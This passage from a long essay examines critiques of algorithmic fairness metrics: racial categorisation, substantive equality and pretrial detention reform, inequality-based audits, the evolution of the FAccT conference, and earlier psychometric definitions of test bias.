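The group criteria require data that record each person's race, though they do not require anyone to imagine a change of race. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticises researchers for treating race as a single variable with a few values and racial groups as interchangeable. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) describes a dilemma in which a system built without racial categories will reflect the inequality in its data, while one that uses them relies on categories that were unequal from the start.

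In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, all from the FAccT conferences of 2018 to 2020. Of these, 36 gave race some formal role, but 12 of them left the categories for a later user to specify. The other 24 used 14 different classification schemes. The most common, in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. None of the papers used the exact categories of the US census.

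Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their choice of groups. Some authors used the categories that came with the data, and others needed two groups because their algorithm could not handle more. One team had no data on sensitive characteristics and used the first two-valued feature in the dataset as a substitute. Only three papers explained how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them in "other", and one left them out.

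Such choices can change a result. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 white applicants, 40 of 100 Black applicants, and 18 of 20 applicants who are both Black and white. If an auditor leaves out the last group, the racial gap in approvals is 20 percentage points. If the auditor counts them as Black, the gap is about 12 points, and if the auditor counts them in both groups, it is about 17. An auditor who does not have to explain the choice can pick the most convenient figure.

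The study covers the early years of one conference, so it may not describe later work, and one author did all the coding. Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings can call for different categories, but the failure to explain the choice of categories is harder to excuse. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) has since proposed a standard document, the CIRCSheet, in which developers record how they chose racial categories and assigned people to them.

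### Better formal work, or less of it

Buyl and De Bie describe eight limitations that they consider inherent in technical approaches to fairness, including unreliable outcomes and crude groups. Three others are familiar from the theorems and the abstraction traps: there is no universal definition of fairness, a solution for one setting may not suit another, and software rarely controls the final decision.

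Almost all methods also need sensitive data, which people may have good reason to withhold. Revealing someone's sexual orientation to check for bias, for example, could expose that person to harm. Developers can test only for biases they have thought of. One technology worker told researchers that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Finally, companies can abuse the freedom to choose a label, a set of groups and a metric by picking the combination that suits their business.

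Buyl and De Bie do not expect AI research alone to remove these limitations, although they still regard fair AI as "a valuable tool as part of broader solutions". Obermeyer and colleagues are more optimistic and write that "label biases are fixable". The two views differ partly because the hospital could check the cost label against blood tests and diagnoses, while no court has a comparable record of the crimes that police never detected.

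Much of this criticism calls for better formal work. Measurement theory is a statistical discipline, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with an ordinary calibration test, applied to illness as well as to cost. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls for protocols to assess the validity of prediction targets and features. Tests of validity and reliability can also guide repairs. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that an invalid measure of bias in language software may still work for another kind of bias. An unreliable measure may rest on a sound theory and need only better proxies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' output.

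Even Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose more modelling, in the form of "constitutive diagrams". These would set out the practices and beliefs that make up a category such as sex, so that people could argue about which of them a fair procedure may act on. The proposal is at an early stage, and it is not yet clear how anyone would use such a diagram to test an algorithm.

Better measurement would not settle other parts of the criticism. Consequential validity depends on what sort of society people want, and no statistical test can decide that. Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness itself as a construct whose meaning people have disputed for millennia. In their view, ProPublica's error rate balance and Northpointe's predictive parity express different ideas of what fairness is, rather than rival measurements of the same idea. Presenting the choice between them as mathematics hides it from the people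 it affects. A court with a perfect record of every crime would still have to make that choice if the groups' base rates differed.

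## Substantive equality and the study of institutions

Many critics of fairness metrics want courts, employers and universities to ask why base rates differ between groups and what happens to the people a decision goes against. Both questions belong to an older debate about what equality requires.

Formal equality is the principle that like cases should be treated alike. A university that follows it judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores. American law on disparate treatment, which forbids treating people differently because of race or sex, rests on this principle. Substantive equality requires removing social hierarchy as well as treating people equally at the moment of decision. Its defenders point out that Black pupils in the United States have worse educational opportunities than white pupils on average, so a uniform standard reproduces the inequality of schools in university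 admissions. The law on disparate impact, which restricts neutral-looking rules that burden some groups more heavily, partly reflects this view.

A university that holds all applicants to a uniform standard reproduces the inequality in their schooling. If it instead practises affirmative action, giving disadvantaged applicants special consideration, it provokes lawsuits and may stigmatise the people it helps. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that this dilemma looks inescapable only to people who consider admissions alone. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, he describes two other kinds of reform. A government can narrow the gap in schooling before anyone applies. It can also create more ways to live well without a degree, so that rejection does less harm.

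### Green's proposal for pretrial detention

Green makes the same argument about COMPAS. He objects both to people who defend one criterion and to people who try to balance several, because both groups look only at the moment when a judge releases or detains someone. His main example is a risk tool that never makes a mistake. It would satisfy predictive parity and error rate balance together, and by ProPublica's counts it would label 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants high-risk. Green holds that the difference in offending is real, not merely a product of policing, and that past and present discrimination caused it. Detaining people on the strength of accurate predictions would therefore punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. (A perfect tool would halve the racial gap in COMPAS's labels without closing it.)

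Green proposes a three-step procedure. Reformers first ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the usual formal methods. Otherwise, reformers look for reforms that would reduce either problem, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help.

Green's "relational response" reduces the disparities that feed into a decision. In the pretrial case, this means weakening the link between race and the risk of reoffending. He cites research that wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and he recommends decriminalising behaviour that legislators made criminal to subjugate minorities. Algorithms could play a small part, for example by helping eligible families get benefits or by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records. Several American states already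 use software to clear these records.

The structural response reduces the harm to people whom a court judges unfavourably. A state can stop detaining people charged with minor or non-violent offences, whatever their risk score. It can offer high-risk defendants social and material support instead of detaining them, using risk scores to help direct that support. It can also limit the damage done by detention, which makes defendants more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later. Green argues that such reforms need not sacrifice public safety, citing a study by Dobbie and colleagues in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect.

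### Does this escape the theorem?

Green accepts the mathematics. What he disputes is that it limits reform, and his two strategies bear on the theorems in different ways.

Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems, so the relational response would end the conflict if it succeeded completely and reduce it if it succeeded partly. Suppose better schools and housing cut the higher base rate in the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people from 50 to 35 per cent, and the label kept the same predictive value and false negative rate. That group's false positive rate would fall from 40 to 22 per cent, against 17 per cent for the other group. But such changes take years, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. Green criticises both predictive parity and error rate balance but does not rank them.

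Base rates can also differ without any injustice, as with a disease that is more common in women than in men. Green's own procedure might call for the formal methods in that case, and the theorems would then apply in full.

The structural response reduces the harm from errors without changing the disparity in error rates. If the maximum penalty in Chouldechova's calculation were one month instead of 12, the same gap in false positive rates would make penalties for Black defendants with no new arrest about six days longer on average, instead of two and a half months longer.

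Replacing detention with help changes who has reason to complain. If a high-risk label brought a place on a job programme, the people wronged by errors would include those who needed a place and did not get one. Among defendants who had a new arrest, COMPAS gave a low-risk label to a larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants, so white defendants in this group would miss out at a higher rate. Anyone who objects to unequal error rates as such would still object. Green could reply that this gap works against racial hierarchy instead of reinforcing it. That is a reasonable reply, but it settles the conflict with a judgement that some disparities matter more than others.

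So the word "escaping" in Green's title is accurate only if unequal base rates are completely removed. Elsewhere he writes more cautiously of "reducing the stakes of the dilemma", and says that without social hierarchies the impossibility would not arise or at least "would not be so concerning". That is still a substantial claim, because if a county detains almost nobody, it matters little which criterion its risk score violates. Green and Hu (2018) had drawn a similarly modest lesson in *The Myth in the Methodology*, arguing that the theorems prove there are no easy answers about fairness without ruling out right ones.

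### Ideal and non-ideal theories of justice

Deciding which disparities matter requires a theory of justice, and philosophers disagree about where such a theory should start. In ideal theory, they first describe a perfectly just society, usually assuming that nearly everyone in it acts justly. They then treat each difference between that society and the real one as an injustice to correct. In non-ideal theory, they start with an actual complaint, look for its causes, and ask who has the duty and the power to address it. They still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might solve the problem, to be revised if they fail in practice.

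Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most fairness research is small-scale ideal theory. Researchers imagine a fair world in which some quantity is equal across groups, measure how far the actual world is from it, and adjust an algorithm to reduce that distance. Anderson had criticised similar reasoning in an argument against affirmative action. A perfectly just society might ignore race, but an unjust society doesn't necessarily become more just by doing so, because ignoring race can block policies meant to repair past discrimination.

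Fazelpour and Lipton, like Narayanan, point out that equality between groups is compatible with injustice. In their example, a judge who denies parole to every prisoner without considering the details of any case treats all groups equally but wrongs many prisoners.

Parity metrics are usually also symmetric, meaning they give the same result whichever group is ahead. In American higher education, white students are under-represented relative to East Asian students, and Black students relative to white students. Both gaps violate statistical parity. The gap between Black and white students follows a well-documented history of discrimination against Black people, while East Asian students are ahead despite discrimination against them. A university that treated the two gaps alike would ignore this history, which ought to guide its policy.

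Closing a gap without studying its cause can do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment that Lipton and others ran on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex. It learned to favour applicants interested in fields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and to mark down those interested in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women applying in machine learning, where they were scarcest, even though the overall admission rates looked fair.

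On this account the impossibility theorems are unsurprising. Earlier decisions by many people and institutions produced the features, groups and outcomes in the data, and the present decision-maker controls only the predictions. The theorems confirm that one agent cannot make an unjust world match an ideal in every respect by adjusting predictions alone. Fazelpour and Lipton add that this is a problem for ideal theory itself, because an ideal gives no basis for choosing which gap to close first when someone can close one only by widening another.

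Non-ideal theory doesn't give an easy answer either, because it requires a causal account of how an injustice arose, which is often disputed, and a way to divide responsibility. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the metrics don't address how much an employer should do when discrimination in schools has left some applicants less qualified, but they offer no method for deciding this.

### Inequality and power as formal quantities

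Green warns that putting substantive equality into a mathematical model would narrow and distort it. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, share many of his concerns but express them mathematically. Their main step is to separate "merit", which is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity, from the outcome that matters to the person concerned, such as income or time in jail. Fairness criteria compare people of equal merit, whereas Kasy and Abebe ask how a decision rule changes the distribution of outcomes across the whole population.

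They construct examples in which a reform makes decisions fairer but increases inequality between people. In one, half the population belongs to a disadvantaged group, half of each group is productive, and a job is worth one unit of income. Members of the advantaged group already have one unit of income from elsewhere. The employer can observe productivity perfectly and hires every productive applicant. A subsidy also makes it worthwhile to hire unproductive applicants from the disadvantaged group.

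| | Income with the subsidy | Income without the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |

With the subsidy, all of the advantaged hires are productive but only half of the disadvantaged hires are, which violates predictive parity. Abolishing the subsidy restores parity but raises the variance of income, a measure of inequality, from 0.19 to 0.5. The example shows that restoring predictive parity can increase inequality. It does not establish that the subsidy is a good policy, because it leaves out who pays for it.

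Kasy and Abebe then used ProPublica's data to estimate how three sets of scores would affect time in jail.

| | Rearrested among those with scores above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Range covering the middle half of all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one point lower for Black defendants and one point higher for white defendants | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 24 days |
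| COMPAS scores as they were | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. The racial gap in jail time almost doubles between the first row and the second, from 12.2 to 23.5 days. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between racial groups rises at each step, but in their figures the gap is slightly smaller with perfect prediction, at 23.0 days. The spread in jail time among all defendants grows sharply in that scenario. The estimates also depend on what they call a strong assumption, that among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, such as race, age, charge and criminal history, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects time in jail.

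Their treatment of power starts from decisions and works backwards. An economist normally assigns each person a welfare weight, which states how much one unit of benefit to that person counts, and then looks for the best policy. Kasy and Abebe take a policy as given and calculate the weights that would make it the best one. If a place on a programme costs c, it is worth giving to a person only when

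weight × expected benefit > c.

Suppose a place on a health programme costs 10 units and would bring a benefit of 20 units to one type of patient and 40 to another. A hospital that admits the first type and rejects the second acts as if each unit of benefit is worth more than 0.5 for the first type and less than 0.25 for the second. Its rule therefore gives the first type more than twice the weight of the second, whether or not anyone intended this. Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as one measure of social power. This measure can show whose interests a rule favours, but their larger question about power is who got to choose the rule, and answering it also requires history and politics.

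To apply this method, an auditor chooses an outcome, a measure of inequality and a population, estimates how the decision affects the outcome for different people, and compares the proposed rule with the existing one. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) extends this line of work to decision-makers whose own goal is to reduce inequality. Researchers can therefore study institutions with equations, though Green's warning still has some force, since the variance of incomes does not capture whether one group treats another as inferior.

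### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm's statistics are fair is close to a category error, and he wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead. By a bureaucracy he means any organisation, public or private, in which senior officials make policies and junior staff, such as caseworkers, apply them to individuals. He disputes almost every part of how technologists often picture this process. In their picture, officials first state their goals, then find the policy that best achieves them, and finally hand it to staff who carry it out faithfully. If that were accurate, software could do everything after the first step.

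His case against the first step relies on the political scientist Charles Lindblom. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) opens with an administrator who has to set a policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, and score every possible policy. Real administrators compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, and choose values and policies together.

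Lindblom thought they had no alternative, because the importance of a value depends on how much of it is at stake. Someone may be unable to say whether liberty matters more than safety, yet have a clear view on whether to detain 100 more people to prevent two burglaries. They might answer differently if the detentions would prevent 50 burglaries. A general ranking of liberty and safety would lose this information. Officials with different values can also agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. Bendor (2015) writes in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning has held up well.

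This is a problem for machine learning, which usually needs a stated objective before training starts. If officials cannot supply one, the most persistent party may impose its own, or programmers may choose whatever is convenient. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where the aim of saving the most years of life competes with other considerations, such as what different patients deserve. He argues that the move to algorithms has favoured that aim, with little public debate about such a large change in medical ethics.

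Lindblom's argument also weakens a common defence of formal methods, that they force officials to make their values explicit. An official who has to put a number on liberty in the abstract may make one up. Narayanan proposes discussing values while building the model. Officials could examine several trained models, see whom each would detain or help, and revise their aims in response. Lindblom's administrators do something similar, though software would let officials compare more options.

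The last step of the technologists' picture fails because junior staff use judgement, as Kentucky's judges did when they responded differently to the same recommendation. Narayanan defends some of this discretion because no policy anticipates every case. Judges often depart from a risk score for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. A caseworker who meets an unusual case may also rethink what the policy means, whereas a conventional predictive model applies the boundary it has already learned. Narayanan therefore wants researchers to study how well a tool helps staff recognise its mistakes, and how to give people a workable way to appeal.

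### What risk justifies detention?

Narayanan still wants researchers to use numbers, but he thinks they have measured accuracy and parity intensively while leaving other important choices, such as the threshold for detention, to intuition. Many studies compare algorithms with judges at a given detention rate but do not address how high that rate should be.

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure the trade-off directly. American constitutional law allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. They take this to mean that detention must at least prevent more harm than it causes, and that the harm to the defendant counts in full, because a court may not punish someone before conviction. The survey that Narayanan cites asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the victim,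 and to say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or suffer a burglary. This avoids valuing the harms in dollars, which would be misleading because a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson report that the median survey respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The median answers were almost identical among people who had experienced jail or crime, personally or through a loved one.

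On these figures, jailing someone for a month makes sense only if it prevents, on average, one crime as bad as an aggravated assault. In a validation study of COMPAS, 2.5 per cent of the highest-risk group had a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence that would have led to an arrest. By the median respondent's valuation, those detentions would do 40 times as much harm as the offence. Not every violent offence leads to an arrest, but even if only a quarter did, the detentions would still do ten times as much harm as the offences they prevented.

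The choices people imagine in a survey may differ from their real ones, some violent crimes are much worse than an assault, and the calculation omits both the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood and the public cost of jails. Stevenson and Mayson also acknowledge a strong intuition that an accused person's welfare should, at least sometimes, count for less than a victim's. Someone who believes that the state may never jail people for what they might do will reject the whole calculation. Still, a margin of ten or 40 to one allows for large errors. The numbers also support Green's structural response, because courts applying so high a threshold would detain very few people of any race on grounds of risk.

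The survey follows Lindblom's advice by asking people to choose between specific alternatives and inferring their values from the answers. Narayanan suggests similar work on other choices that officials treat as fixed. Suppose an agency has $1 million, each place on a programme costs $1,000, and half of all applicants are in serious need. If the agency spends $200,000 on a model that raises the share of places going to people in serious need from 50 to 60 per cent, it reaches 480 of them. If it chooses at random instead, it reaches 500.

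Narayanan describes this programme as a possible third wave of research. The first wave measured and corrected the statistics of particular algorithms. The second wave, a term he takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, took a more structural approach and asked which systems should be built at all. Narayanan considers such questions vital but "somewhat blunt", and thinks the second wave engaged too little with technical detail. A third wave would seek larger reforms than adjusting a model's weights, accept that these reforms are political, and still use quantitative methods. He is aware that quantification carries a risk. Cost-benefit analysis has long been used to oppose regulation, because the costs of a rule are often easier to count than its benefits.

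### Practical and political objections

Developers may find little in institutional analysis that they can act on. A programmer who works on risk scores can adjust a cut-off but cannot equalise schools or rewrite bail law. Green concedes that he offers no precise roadmap, but argues that none could exist because the reforms within reach depend on local politics. Following the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, he suggests listing desirable reforms, keeping those that would probably work, and then picking those that could win enough support. He also recommends experiments, before a tool goes into use, on how people respond to its advice.

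The objection is fair against Green's general principles, which two competent teams could follow and still do quite different things. It is weaker against Kasy and Abebe's audit or Narayanan's questions about thresholds and access, which analysts can answer with data. Developers also don't make some of the most important choices. Legislatures, for example, decide whether risk is a ground for detention, so it is reasonable to address the argument to legislators.

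Narayanan himself raises the political objection that these aims lack public support, noting that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States. In 2016 journalists found that white residents in areas they examined were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. The case raises the questions of how far the company should go to offset a history of segregation and who should decide. Narayanan thinks that scholars can write a fairness definition to support almost any answer, and that whichever they choose will meet fierce resistance if the public rejects it.

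A lender that uses a fairness metric to equalise approval rates is also moving benefits from some people to others, and the technical language makes this harder to see. Weinberg (2022) recounts an earlier case in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critiques. When American civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers' use of risk classes to set prices, the industry presented fairness as a complex technical matter. The argument then shifted from whether insurers should classify people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate.

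Green answers that reformers can proceed in small steps, some of which need no redistribution of income. Releasing people charged with minor offences can even save money. But bail reform has met a strong backlash over public safety, even though respondents to Stevenson and Mayson's survey greatly dreaded jail. One possible reason is that the survey made people imagine themselves as the detainee, which voters seldom have to do. Narayanan wants fairness researchers to work on changing public opinion. Some have told him that this would take too long, and that marginalised communities have waited long enough.

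## How far the field turned, and whether the theorems caused it

According to a common account, computer scientists tried to define fairness, proved in 2016 that their definitions conflict, and so found that fairness is a political question, after which the field turned to law and social science. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University, gave an early version in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, written after the first meeting of the FAccT conference, then called FAT\*, in 2018. He wrote that incompatible definitions had left fairness "exposed as an inherently political question with no compelling scientific answer".

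The account is about half right. Social research grew, especially at FAccT, but formal work continued elsewhere. The evidence that the theorems caused the change is weak.

### What FAccT publishes

In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and three colleagues examined the 224 papers and abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Jon Kleinberg, one of the five, had also co-written one of the impossibility proofs. Two of the five labelled each paper by topic, field and method. A paper could get several labels, so the shares of papers under each label add up to more than 100 per cent.

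| Label | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Topic: fairness | 69% |
| Topic: transparency | 26% |
| Topic: accountability | 26% |
| Topic: long-term impact | 17% |
| Field: science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 61% |
| Field: humanities, social sciences and arts | 30% |
| Field: philosophy | 11% |
| Field: law | 10% |

Laufer and colleagues concluded that quantitative work on fairness had received a disproportionate share of attention, at the expense of policy and governance. Most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few with fair procedures. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 13 used COMPAS.

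None of these labels isolates formal work. The label for quantitative empirical methods, which 19 per cent of papers received, covers experiments and surveys but not proofs or new algorithms. In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) counted only papers with at least one formal definition of fairness and a decision based on a model. They found 87 among FAccT's 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, or 21 per cent, and 52 among 265 at AIES, a similar conference on AI, ethics and society. The true shares are somewhat higher, because the totals include abstracts that they had ruled out in advance. Even so, papers of this kind were probably a minority at FAccT from early on, so there is less of a turn to explain.

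The mix of topics was also changing. Laufer and colleagues ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the 186 full-length papers. The vocabulary of law, social science and ethics became more common over the four years, and a surge in 2021 made it one of the largest themes of the period. The theme of accountability grew every year.

For later years the best figures come from the organisers. The conference received 725 submissions in 2024 and more in each of the next two years. FAccT (2025) reported that more than half of the 2025 submissions carried the tag "evaluations and evaluation practices", which made the tag nearly useless for finding reviewers. In 2026 the organisers counted accepted papers by primary focus area, and ACM FAccT gives these figures for the 325 papers:

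| Primary focus area, 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

System development, a tenth of the programme, includes both the design of fairer algorithms and their theoretical analysis. New fairness metrics are grouped with audits and qualitative studies under evaluations, so formal work makes up more than a tenth, by an unknown amount. These categories don't match Laufer and colleagues' labels, so comparing the two tables would not show a trend. But more than half of the papers, 178 of 325, were mainly about people's experiences, power, law or moral philosophy rather than formal work.

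Part of the explanation is that FAccT's 2026 call for papers excluded work without "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems". Researchers with a new theorem but nothing to say about its use have to submit it elsewhere.

### Where the formal work went

Researchers have plenty of places to publish technical work on fairness. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) lists the Symposium on the Foundations of Responsible Computing, which favours mathematically rigorous work, and the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, which now take computational papers on fairness.

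Counts across venues suggest that research on AI bias has grown. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on the subject from databases, citations and FAccT's proceedings, including 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. The largest category, with 319 papers, is general fairness and bias mitigation. Together with work on language models, it accounts for much of the increase after 2022. The collection is only a sample, and the category mixes proofs and methods with other general work, but the counts are still evidence against the view that the field gave up on technical fairness.

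Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, labelled 1,570 papers from computer science and law using their titles and abstracts. The share that focused on a particular domain, such as health or employment, rose from 12 per cent in 2016 to 28 per cent in 2023. A paper counted only if the researchers engaged with the domain, for instance by consulting experts or examining the relevant law, so testing a method on the COMPAS data did not by itself count as studying criminal justice. The other 72 per cent of papers in 2023 still treated fairness in general terms, four years after Selbst and colleagues had warned against leaving out the setting. Legal authors were much more likely than computer scientists to focus on a domain.

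So the field split more than it turned.

### How the two camps see each other

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 (6.5 per cent) replied. The low response rate makes the answers better evidence of what the complaints were than of how many people shared them. Three-quarters of the respondents had technical expertise. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

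The respondents described a divide between technical researchers, social scientists and activists. One had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers", and another complained that FAccT scholarship was now all criticism. But others found the conference technocratic, and one could not recall reading a FAccT paper that had nothing to do with machine learning. Respondents rated algorithm development fairly high for intellectual merit, but below three of the other four topics for impact on society and for future priority.

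In 2022, Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of whom worked on the same EU-funded project. Those who had started working on fairness early remembered that other computer scientists were indifferent to it. One had searched the internet for "fair analytics" and found only a job fair for analysts.

They disagreed about how far to follow the critics. A professor in Belgium thought computer scientists should correct distortions in data and leave political questions alone. A professor in Germany wanted colleagues to stop treating fairness as "just another machine learning problem". Several wanted to involve the people a system affects, but rarely got far. One sent doctoral students with no formal training in ethnography to do ethnographic studies that lasted only a few days, though such studies normally take much longer. Another tested a system on colleagues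 to avoid the trouble of recruiting users.

Fahimi and colleagues trace the gap partly to how laboratories organise work. Projects run for three to five years, and their leaders have to keep existing staff employed and publishing. Formal work suits those staff, needs only a dataset, and produces a metric that a bank or insurer can use. Social research needs new people, new methods and more time. This convincingly explains why formal work survived the theorems, since proving that definitions conflict doesn't change which staff a laboratory has to keep employed. Fahimi and colleagues interviewed only computer scientists, so it is unclear whether social scientists face similar pressures.

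### Three possible causes

The dates fit the common account. ProPublica published its investigation in May 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues released their impossibility proof that September, and the best-known critiques followed from 2018. Some critics did start from the theorems. Green and Hu wrote about what the impossibility result does and doesn't prove, and Green later set out to escape it. The theorems also showed computer scientists mathematically that choosing a definition of fairness requires a value judgement, which probably made some of them more willing to listen to lawyers and sociologists.

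Most of the critiques, however, do not depend on the theorems. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of whole social systems, a claim that would be just as true or false if all the metrics were compatible. They drew on employment law and the sociology of technology. Jacobs and Wallach based their argument on measurement theory in social science, and Narayanan took much of his from political science of the 1950s. Benthall himself cites Kleinberg and colleagues for the conflict between definitions, but cites Max Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) and Hannah Arendt for the worry that mathematical reasoning escapes moral and political scrutiny. The most visible effect of the theorems was more mathematics, in the form of relaxed criteria, new algorithms and arguments about which criteria to drop.

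Lawyers and social scientists helped to run FAccT from the beginning, rather than waiting for the formal approach to fail. The first meeting took place at New York University's law school, and many of the committee chairs were law professors. Deborah Hellman's talk on why discrimination is wrong was one of the two keynotes that Benthall describes. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues presented a paper, first released in December 2017, that used the history of risk assessment in criminal sentencing to question the assumptions behind fair machine learning. The organisers wanted this mixture, and FAccT's *Strategic Plan* commits the conference to being a home for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines.

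Events outside universities are a third explanation. ProPublica's article came before the theorems and helped to set off both the mathematical work and the criticism, so it may account for some of the apparent influence of one on the other. Lenders and Oloo note a rise in papers on criminal risk assessment after the article, and a similar rise in papers on employment after the 2018 news that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men.

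Companies' use of fairness research also gave people reasons to distrust it. Benthall recalls that when Buolamwini and Gebru told the 2018 conference that companies had improved their facial analysis software, some people in the audience saw a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate better surveillance. Software that worked equally well for every group would still have troubled those others, so conflicts between fairness metrics did not cause their unease.

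Respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues warned of "fair-washing", in which a company uses a narrow notion of fairness to excuse what it already does. One computer scientist whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed worked with an insurer that did not necessarily think its models were unfair, but wanted to prepare for legislation and perhaps influence it. Another said that companies had ignored fairness until it became a legal issue, as they had once done with privacy.

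These causes overlap, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the theorems. The closest available comparison is an earlier field that went through something very similar.

### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger American employers and by institutions with federal funding. People soon asked whether the tests that colleges and employers used were discriminatory, and psychologists began to define test bias mathematically. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that these psychologists anticipated much of the later work on algorithms.

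T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, wrote the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. She called a test biased against a group if a single formula for predicting performance from scores consistently overestimated or underestimated how the group's members performed. At three colleges she compared SAT scores with later grades, identifying Black students partly from class photographs, and found little evidence of bias.

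| Author | A test or its use is fair if | Later counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | people equally likely to succeed in a job are equally likely to get it | a special case of individual fairness |
| Thorndike, 1971 | the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed is the same in each group | the ratio that Miconi used in 2017 |
| Cole, 1973 | the same share of those who would succeed is selected in each group | equality of opportunity |
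| Linn, 1973 | the same share of those selected succeeds in each group | predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | both kinds of error are equally common in each group | error rate balance |

(Linn, Petersen and Novick described these criteria without recommending them.)

Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that several definitions conflict. He restated them as conditions on correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Let A be group membership, R the test score and Y later performance, and let ρ be the correlation between two of them. Darlington's four criteria were:

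1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y), which is Cleary's definition;
2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), which is Thorndike's;
3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y);
4. ρ(A,R) = 0.

Suppose that group and performance have a correlation of 0.2, and score and performance a correlation of 0.5. Criteria 1 to 4 would then require the correlation between group and score to be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 respectively, so a test could meet at most one of them. Criteria 1 to 3 agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Criteria 1 and 3 also resemble their fairness conditions. When group, score and performance all follow a normal distribution, criterion 1 requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group, and criterion 3 requires people who perform equally well to have the same distribution of scores, whatever their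 group.

Formal work flourished for another five years after Darlington's proof, which suggests that a proof of this kind can't turn a field towards social analysis. Cole, Linn, and Petersen and Novick all published their definitions after his proof, and in March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject.

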